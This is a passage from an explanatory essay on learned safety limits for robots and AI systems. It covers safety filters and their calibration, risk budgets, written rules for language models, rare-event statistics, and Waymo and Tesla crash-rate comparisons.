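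In a simulated test, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking either over. Its policy had learned to lift the block even when a neighbor fell, despite a penalty for this. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with SQRL, which estimates the risk of failure and steps in when it exceeds a chosen threshold. They ran each version 50 times:

| | Lifted the block safely | Knocked a block over | Did not finish |
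|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

For the real robot arm, the researchers trained one policy on 100 demonstrations of people lifting the bag by its closed end. This was safe for the people because the researchers had sealed the opening from the inside. With an open bag, the policy often spilled most of the candy. The grip was therefore unsafe for the robot, but a learner could not have inferred from the demonstrations that it should forbid it. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, though about a quarter of runs still had one. In all but one of those, less than 5% of the bag's contents fell out. The filter also barely interfered with a good policy.

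The guarantee holds only relative to the robot's training data and failure labels. According to Nakamura and colleagues, even a perfect solution would only ensure that the robot does all it can to avoid failure in its representation of the world. When they trained a simulated car's world model on data without right turns, the filter treated a collision as unavoidable if only a right turn could have prevented it. That mistake was on the side of caution, but a model can also predict an escape that doesn't exist, as Seo and colleagues found with the car that seemed to jump to safety.

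The filter's designers add their own risk tolerance when they define failure and choose a margin. One dropped Skittle counted as a failure for the arm, but the robot with the blocks could touch, push and tilt them, and a block counted as fallen once it leaned to within about 57 degrees of the ground. In theory the filter should step in when V reaches zero, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 for the blocks and 0.3 for the candy, since practitioners often add a margin for errors and delays.

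### How many safe actions a filter must refuse

A filter that works with a compressed picture of the world may be unable to distinguish a safe action from a dangerous one. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how much caution this requires. They group similar situations and actions into cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse a dangerous action only by refusing everything else in its cell. If 300 of 1,000 safe actions share a cell with at least one dangerous action, the filter must refuse at least 30% of the safe actions to refuse every dangerous one. Mootz and colleagues call this proportion the overlap.

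Practical filters can make finer distinctions than this and usually allow some misses. The developer chooses an acceptable miss rate, say 1%, and tests the filter on dangerous actions held back from training. The developer then sets the threshold so that the filter has at most a 1% chance of accepting a new dangerous action. A 1% miss rate requires at least 99 held-back examples, and a 0.1% miss rate requires 999. This method limits missed dangers, the mistake that matters most for safety, whereas Seo and colleagues' calibration limited needless vetoes.

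The guarantee holds only if dangers in use resemble those in the test, so it doesn't cover kinds of danger the test left out. It also applies to each dangerous action, not to each trip or year. If the robot's main controller proposes 1,000 dangerous actions a year, a 1% miss rate could let about ten through.

Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of representing the environment for a filter in a navigation task. At the same miss rate, a separate network that learned only from safety labels refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. A developer who chooses a better representation can therefore sometimes get a more useful robot without accepting more risk.

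### Choosing the budget outright

Once an algorithm has learned a cost function, a developer can replace the demonstrators' budget with a chosen number.

Suppose the delivery company decides that its fleet, which makes a million trips a year, may injure at most one person every 20 years, or one per 20 million trips. If each passage through the alley has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone, the robots may use it 500 times a year, instead of 100,000 times at the workers' rate. If each passage saves three minutes, the stricter budget prevents almost ten injuries a year and adds about 5,000 hours of delivery time. The company can show these figures to the people who live behind the doors.

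However, a chosen number can have unexpected effects. Halving SQRL's threshold, for example, prevented only a few more falls but left most runs unfinished. Developers therefore need to test several values before choosing one. The budget also controls only what the cost function measures. If the odds of an injury in the alley are twice what the company believes, a robot that keeps exactly to the budget will injure twice as many people as planned.

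### Written rules for language models

A developer can't easily give a chatbot a budget in injuries, because nobody knows how many people a reply will hurt. Anthropic's constitution for Claude instead says that Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that works best across all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to harm others. Other requests are fine even if most senders mean harm, because the answer could do little damage. Refusing at one in a thousand means turning away 999 people to stop one, so the constitution openly states a risk attitude.

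Developers can train a model to reason about written rules before it answers, or use the rules to grade its replies during training, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues reported that grading replies this way improved safety, particularly for requests with both harmless and harmful uses. It also made the remaining failures less severe and the models more helpful, so the safety gains did not come simply from more refusals. Developers can also give the rules to a separate classifier that reads them each time it checks a request. Changing the limit then only requires editing the text, while a model trained on the rules may need more training.

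One objection is that this merely replaces the annotators' risk tolerance with that of the people who write the rules. A handful of employees may be less representative than a panel of annotators, and their mistakes affect every conversation. In 2025, OpenAI tried to involve more people by comparing its public rules, the Model Spec, with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world. It changed parts of the document, but the company still decided which suggestions to accept.

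The objection is right about who chooses, but a written choice is easier to challenge. NHTSA could object to Tesla's rolling stops, and safety groups could object to its speed margin, because engineers had written them down. A victim of stalking can point to a written rule about locating phones and explain whom it endangers. If the limit is learned from thousands of labels, there is no written rule to point to, and often no single person decided it.

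This advantage depends on the model's behavior matching the text. Models can interpret an ambiguous rule in different ways, as Oesterling and colleagues' annotators did, and training may fail to instill even a clear rule. Critics therefore need to see the model's behavior as well as the rules. When the document doesn't mention a danger, critics have no rule to contest, and the model has to rely on its general judgment, which it learned largely from human writing and other people's ratings.

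## How to verify that a learned limit is safer

Whether a limit comes from recordings, a chosen budget or a written rule, someone has to check what happens to people once a machine follows it. Developers make three different claims about such limits, and they often offer evidence for one as if it supported another:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system matches its data | Agreement with recordings or labels kept out of training | The people behind the data ran the risk too, or overlooked it |
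| The system keeps to a stated limit | Tests or a proof against that limit | The limit is in the wrong place |
| The system causes less harm than the people it learned from | A count of the harm each causes at the same exposure | Some people may be worse off although the total falls |

Suppose the delivery robot enters the alley on 10% of its trips, as the workers did. It matches the recordings and stays within its budget of one entry per ten trips. But if people can't hear its motor, and each passage is therefore twice as likely to injure someone, the robot injures two people per 100,000 trips where the workers injured one. Comparing its behavior with the recordings or auditing its budget would not reveal this increase.

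### How many clean trials are enough

The simplest evidence about harm is a long run without any. Let p be the chance that a trip injures someone. The chance of n trips in a row without an injury is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If each trip independently has a small probability p of causing an injury, the chance of n trips without one is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn = ln 20 ≈ 3. If p were greater than 3/n, a clean record of n trips would have less than a 5% chance, so the company can be 95% confident after such a record that p is below 3/n. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 clean trips. A single injury raises the requirement to about 474,000 trips, and two raise it to about 630,000.

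Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. It also works for subgroups, if n includes only the subgroup. If 3,000 of the robot's 300,000 trips were in snow, the company can rule out only rates above 1 in 1,000 for snow.

The calculation assumes that the trips are independent and resemble the ones the robot will make in use. Sending it down the same empty street 300,000 times would prove very little about its safety in the alley. The software also has to stay the same, and someone has to notice every injury. When researchers report no harm from a medical treatment, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly they looked for it. If a robot knocks someone's arm and drives on, its log won't include the injury unless the victim complains.

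Even a good robot may not produce a clean record. One that injures somebody on exactly 1 in 100,000 trips has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 trips without an injury. A robot twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a robot is dangerous. If the test takes place on real streets, a robot at the 1 in 100,000 rate will also injure about three people on average.

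### Counting miles

In 2016, when Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety on the road. The United States had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, which they used as benchmarks:

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
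|---|---|---|
| That the rate is no higher than the benchmark, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| That a car 20% safer than human drivers is in fact safer | 11 billion | 161 million |

The 275 million miles come from the 3/n rule. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes many more miles, because the precision depends on how many deaths occur. That estimate requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 400 years to cover that distance.

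After driving the 11 billion miles, a car that is 20% safer would have an 80% chance of passing the test. In Kalra and Paddock's formula, the required distance is proportional to (1 − A)/A², where A is the share of deaths that the car prevents. A car that prevents half of them would need about 1.1 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock considered even these figures optimistic, because the calculations treated the human rate as known and fixed. Many injuries go unreported, and the death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complained that Kalra and Paddock ignored two aerospace predecessors from almost 25 years earlier, and called their questions crude. But Kalra and Paddock's basic point about rare events still holds for deaths.

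Distance is no longer an obstacle to verifying injury rates. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 200 times Google's total in 2016 and more than the mileage needed for any of the three injury figures.

It is too early to compare the death rates of robotaxis and human drivers. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes the Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman, who noted that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. That is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, compared with about one death per 80 million miles for American drivers. But with only two crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million.

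The comparison is also slightly unfair to Waymo, because Raifman's figure for Waymo counts crashes per car, while the national figure divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, each has crashed after 100 miles, but there has been only one crash in 200 miles. The engineer Phil Koopman estimates that clear comparisons will be possible after about 2 billion miles.

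### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. That amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes over the total distance driven. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent.

In a fair comparison, the car and the human drivers face similar dangers. Waymo takes its benchmark from police records for the counties where its cars operate, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo does not adjust for the time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages. This could make Waymo look better or worse than it is, depending on when its cars drive.

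Waymo also raises the human injury benchmark because it assumes that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles, the reduction about 74%, and the number of crashes prevented about 510. In September, Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. The direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, but the exact number depends on an estimate of unreported crashes.

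The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers for 2021 to 2024 (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Its researchers read the crash reports that companies must file and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries. The reduction in all such crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The researchers still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

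*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing only the mix of crashes, which requires no mileage but can't show whether crashes became more or less common. Waymo's cars have 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes per mile than its human benchmark. These collisions still make up a larger share of the cars' injury crashes (48%, compared with about 17% in the benchmark) because other kinds of crash fell by more. Someone who knew only the shares might wrongly conclude that the cars are prone to rear-end collisions.

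Several researchers told Zipper they were not convinced. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan objected that Waymo's cars mostly use streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. The benchmark leaves out freeways, which answers much of this objection, but the result is then little evidence of how the cars would do on a highway. Koopman pointed out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven empty, so there are fewer people inside to hurt. But empty seats don't protect people outside the car, and injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 93% and those involving cyclists by 86%.

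Newer cars may also be safer regardless of who drives them. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90% fewer than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference.

Koopman's objection about software is stronger. Waymo updates its software often, and its cars drove most of the 271 million miles on versions it no longer uses. He suggests restarting the mileage count after each major update, which is practical for injuries. In five million miles, human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes and Waymo's cars, at their usual rate, about three. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so if an update made them as dangerous as human drivers, the increase in injury crashes should be noticeable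 within weeks, though a change in the death rate could go unnoticed for years.

Together, these figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the average driver on the same streets, but they are not direct evidence about learned limits. They measure the whole service, including the cars' sensors and remote staff, and the benchmark includes everyone who drives in those cities, whether or not Waymo's software learned from people like them.

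### Tesla's comparison with its own drivers

Tesla's figures for Full Self-Driving (FSD) come from cars that a person supervises. In its European submission, Tesla compares cars using FSD in North America with Teslas that people drove manually with features such as automatic emergency braking. In 2025, collisions that set off an airbag or similar restraint were 40% to 69% less frequent with FSD, depending on the type of road.

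Tesla acknowledges that this comparison does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving. Drivers decide when to switch FSD on, and they may do so when driving is easy. Suppose FSD and human drivers are equally safe, with one crash per million miles in easy conditions and four in hard ones. If half the miles people drive themselves are in easy conditions, they have 2.5 crashes per million miles. If 90% of FSD's miles are in easy conditions, it has 1.3. FSD then appears to prevent 48% of crashes, even though it is no safer than a person in the same conditions.

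Tesla's data show how large such selection effects can be. Across all roads, airbag collisions were 61% rarer with FSD. But 63% of the FSD miles were on highways, the safest roads, compared with 46% of the miles driven by hand. If FSD had driven the same mix of roads as the human drivers, and kept its own collision rate on each type, the reduction would have been about 48%. Nobody can tell how much smaller the reduction would be after also adjusting for rain, darkness and heavy traffic.

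The result also depends on which human drivers FSD is compared with. Tesla also compares FSD in North America with manually driven Teslas in Europe, where collisions are rarer. On major through roads other than highways, FSD's collision rate was 43% lower. But on highways the two rates were nearly equal, at 0.118 and 0.117 per million miles, and on local streets the difference was too small to rule out chance. The comparison shows that "safer than a human driver" can be true for drivers in one place and not in another. It doesn't show how FSD would perform in Europe, because it mixes differences between roads with differences between drivers.

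Every figure also measures the system and its supervisor together. Suppose FSD on its own would cause ten crashes per million miles and attentive drivers prevent 98% of them. The recorded rate would be 0.2 crashes per million miles. If the drivers come to trust the car and prevent only 90%, the rate rises fivefold to 1, even though the software hasn't changed. Tesla argues that regulators should judge the whole arrangement, including its driver monitoring. That is reasonable for approving a supervised system, but it leaves the safety of the learned driving unknown.

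In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council asked the Dutch authority how it had assessed the risk of drivers relying too much on the system over weeks or months. American investigators had recently concluded that such overreliance contributed to two fatal crashes with assisted driving systems. The council also asked for public evidence that FSD adds any safety beyond Europe's mandatory crash-avoidance features.

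In a letter released in June (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), two US senators objected that Tesla's American safety claims compared airbag crashes in its own cars with a broader category of crashes nationwide, and new Teslas with a much older national fleet. The European submission avoids both problems where it compares Teslas with similar Teslas. Another objection applies to both the American claims and the European submission. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. At 20 m/s, a car covers 100 meters in five seconds, so if FSD gets a driver into trouble and the driver takes over 150 meters before the crash, Tesla counts it as manual driving.

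Tesla reports 993,940 miles of testing in Europe without a collision, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. By the 3/n rule, it rules out only collision rates above about three per million miles. Ordinary European drivers of Teslas with the same safety features have about 0.28 airbag collisions per million miles, so they would have about a 75% chance of driving the same distance without one. Tesla's trained operators also drove almost two million miles manually without a collision.

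The 24 million kilometers (about 15 million miles) that RDW counted in the Netherlands without a "relevant incident" may be more informative, but RDW does not define that term in its explanation. At the ordinary European rate, drivers would have about four airbag collisions over that distance, and the chance of none would be around 1%. If RDW counts every such collision as relevant, the figure is good evidence that drivers using FSD crash less often, though they still choose when to use it. If RDW counts only the collisions that FSD caused, the figure is much weaker evidence.

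Tesla could remove the selection effect by making FSD available on randomly chosen days and comparing all driving on those days with all driving on the others, whether or not people switched it on. It could estimate how much supervisors contribute to safety by simulating what the car would have done if they hadn't intervened. The simulation would depend on a model of how other people react, but it would produce a figure for the system on its own.

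### Tests that share a blind spot

Developers rarely count injuries when they test refusal models. They usually set aside some of the labeled replies, train the model on the rest, and check whether its output matches the labels they set aside, which measures how closely the model matches its annotators.

Suppose a test contains 1,000 replies, of which 100 are dangerous, and the annotators recognize only 90. They all miss the other ten, and a larger panel of similar people would too. A model that copies their judgment perfectly scores 100%, while one that catches all 100 scores 99% because its ten extra warnings count as false alarms. A developer who chooses by score would therefore pick the model that misses ten dangerous replies.

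Replacing the annotators with a language model doesn't help if the model learned from similar labels, since it will probably overlook the same ten replies. A company has the same problem when it checks a robot's filter against new recordings of the same workers, or in a simulator where pedestrians always hear the robot coming. These tests can reveal random errors, but not mistakes they share with the training data.

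Records of actual harm can provide a check that doesn't depend on annotators' judgment, because they can include injuries no annotator foresaw. For example, a poison control center could ask callers who mixed cleaning products where they got the idea. But such records arrive late, most victims won't mention a chatbot, and some harms can't be traced to a single reply.

Outside experts can find dangers sooner. A toxicologist would immediately recognize some of the ten replies as dangerous, though probably not those about stalking. Specialists can also share assumptions with one another. A developer can also recruit raters differently, such as through a support group for victims of stalking. If these raters object to replies that the original annotators accepted, someone still has to find out whether they know about a danger the annotators missed or tolerate less risk. Asking them what could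 go wrong, and then checking whether it can, would often settle this.

Another method is to plant known hazards in the test without telling the reviewers. If they find 45 of 50, their true detection rate for hazards of that kind is probably between 78% and 97%. This measures the reviewers' attention and skill well, but only for hazards that somebody knew enough to plant.

Comparing the findings of two groups of reviewers can help estimate how many hazards both missed. If one group finds 40 hazards and the other finds 30, with 20 in common, the second group found half of the first group's hazards. It therefore probably finds about half of all hazards, which suggests a total of 60. Together the groups found 50, so about ten remain. This works only if the groups' errors are independent. If both tend to notice the same things, their findings overlap more and the estimate is too low, so it is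 least reliable when their shared blind spot is largest. Recruiting the groups from different professions makes the estimate more trustworthy.

### What mathematical guarantees cover

Some methods come with a guarantee, and each is only as good as its assumptions.

Conformal prediction, the kind of calibration that Mootz and colleagues used, sets a threshold from held-back examples so that errors on new cases stay below a chosen rate. To see why a 1% miss rate requires 99 dangerous actions, suppose the filter gives each action a danger score and the developer sets the threshold at the lowest score among the 99. A new dangerous action ranked by score with those 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 1% chance of scoring below them all and getting through.

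We don't need to assume the filter is good, because a bad one will just refuse far too much. But we do need new dangers to resemble the 99 earlier ones, and installing the filter can break this assumption by sending the robot into situations it hadn't encountered before.

The 1% is also an average over all the sets of 99 examples that the developer might have collected. An unlucky set gives a higher true miss rate, and about 5% of sets give a rate above 3% (the 3/n rule again, with n = 99). The 1% is an average over kinds of danger as well. If 1% of dangerous actions involve wheelchair users, the filter can miss every one of them and still meet the guarantee.

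High-confidence safety tests limit the chance of deploying an unsafe policy. Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed a general framework for them in *Science* in 2019. The user defines the behavior to avoid and chooses a confidence level. The algorithm uses part of the data to find a promising policy and the rest to test it. If the policy fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of the best policy available.

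One version of the test uses Hoeffding's inequality. If each run costs between 0 and 1, and n independent runs have an average cost of m, then with 95% confidence the true average is at most

m + √( ln 20 / (2n) )

With 1,000 test runs, the added margin is about 0.039, so a robot with a budget of 0.1 alley entries per trip passes only if it enters the alley on no more than about 6% of runs. With 10,000 runs, the margin shrinks to 0.012, and the robot can enter on almost 9% of runs and still pass.

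Hoeffding's inequality works for any costs in that range, but it is inefficient for rare events. Demonstrating an injury rate below 1 in 100,000 this way would take at least 15 billion injury-free runs, compared with 300,000 under the 3/n rule, which relies on each run either injuring someone or not.

The guarantee also applies to only one test. If a developer tries 20 unsafe policies, each with a 5% chance of passing on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. When the new policy has never run, the algorithm must estimate its cost from old recordings by giving more weight to runs the new policy would make more often. It can't do this for behavior that never appears in the recordings. The test also can't detect a danger that the cost function omits.

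Proofs about barrier functions go further, because they cover every state in a region, including ones that no test would reach. A filter with a valid barrier function B keeps the robot safe if four things are true:

- B is negative in every state that is really a failure.
- Wherever B is zero or more, some available action satisfies the barrier inequality, and the filter finds it.
- The model of how the robot moves is correct, or its errors stay within known bounds.
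- The robot's sensors report its state accurately enough.

When B is a neural network, it is difficult to check the inequality everywhere. We can check a grid of points instead. If the inequality holds at a point with a margin of 0.1, and the margin can't change by more than 2 per meter, it also holds within five centimeters of that point. But a robot's state may consist of two coordinates, a heading and a speed, and 200 values of each make 1.6 billion points. Verification software saves work by checking whole regions at once and dividing only those it can't decide. Cameras make the problem much harder, since nobody can list all the images in which a person is about to open a door. Proofs therefore often assume that the robot has already recognized what is around it.

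A developer can prove the barrier inequality and test how accurately the robot moves and senses its surroundings. The developer also has to check that B is negative in every real failure, which depends on the physical environment and is where a learned constraint is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the operators always kept half a meter from the canal, and the robot's filter is proven to keep it at the same distance. If the bank crumbles up to a meter from the edge, the robot will fall in even though it stays within the proven limit. Someone has to inspect the bank to find this mistake, because the proof only shows that the robot will keep half a meter away.

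### Checking one claim: "This filter is twice as safe as our operators"

Suppose the delivery company wants to say this about its robots. Its operators injure about one person per 100,000 trips. Before anyone accepts the claim, the company should be able to answer these questions:

1. *What counts as harm?* The company should count every injury to anyone, including bruises and people behind the doors. Counting alley entries or agreement with the operators would test a different claim.

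2. *Which operators?* The baseline must include those whom the company dismissed after an accident. It must also be recent, because a baseline from before the warehouse improved its lighting would make the robots look better than they are.

3. *Are the trips comparable?* A computer should assign each trip at random to an operator or a robot. If a robot gives up and a worker finishes the delivery, any injury on that trip counts against the robot, because the trip was assigned to it.

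4. *Are there enough trips?* Suppose robots and operators make equal numbers of trips. If the robots were exactly twice as safe, they would cause one injury in three. The chance that they cause none of the first eight is (2/3)⁸ ≈ 4%, so a result of eight to zero supports the claim with 95% confidence. If the robots have injured one person, the operators must have injured at least 12. Eight injuries by operators take about 800,000 trips, plus as many by robots. Even robots ten times as safe as the operators have only a 45% chance of making their 800,000 trips without an injury. If the company has just 100,000 clean robot trips, the true rate could still be three times the operators' rate.

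5. *Did the company decide in advance when to stop?* If it checks the score every week and announces the result as soon as it looks good, it will sooner or later get a good result by luck.

6. *What could the robots do that the operators never did?* The company should send padded dummies out of the doors, measure whether people can hear the motor, and ask those who work along the alley about near misses. These checks can't establish that the robots are twice as safe, but they can disprove it long before the 800,000th trip.

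7. *Who else was keeping people safe?* If a remote supervisor watched ten robots during the trial and will watch a hundred afterward, the result doesn't carry over. The same is true after a major software update.

8. *Who gains and who loses?* The company should report injuries separately for its own staff, pedestrians and people along the alley, together with the added delivery time. Robots could halve the total by sparing the workers who used to strain their backs, while injuring more people behind the doors.

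If the answers hold up, the company can say that, over 1.6 million randomly assigned trips in this town, robots with this version of the filter and one supervisor per ten robots injured nobody, while operators injured eight people. This claim is narrower than the company's original one.
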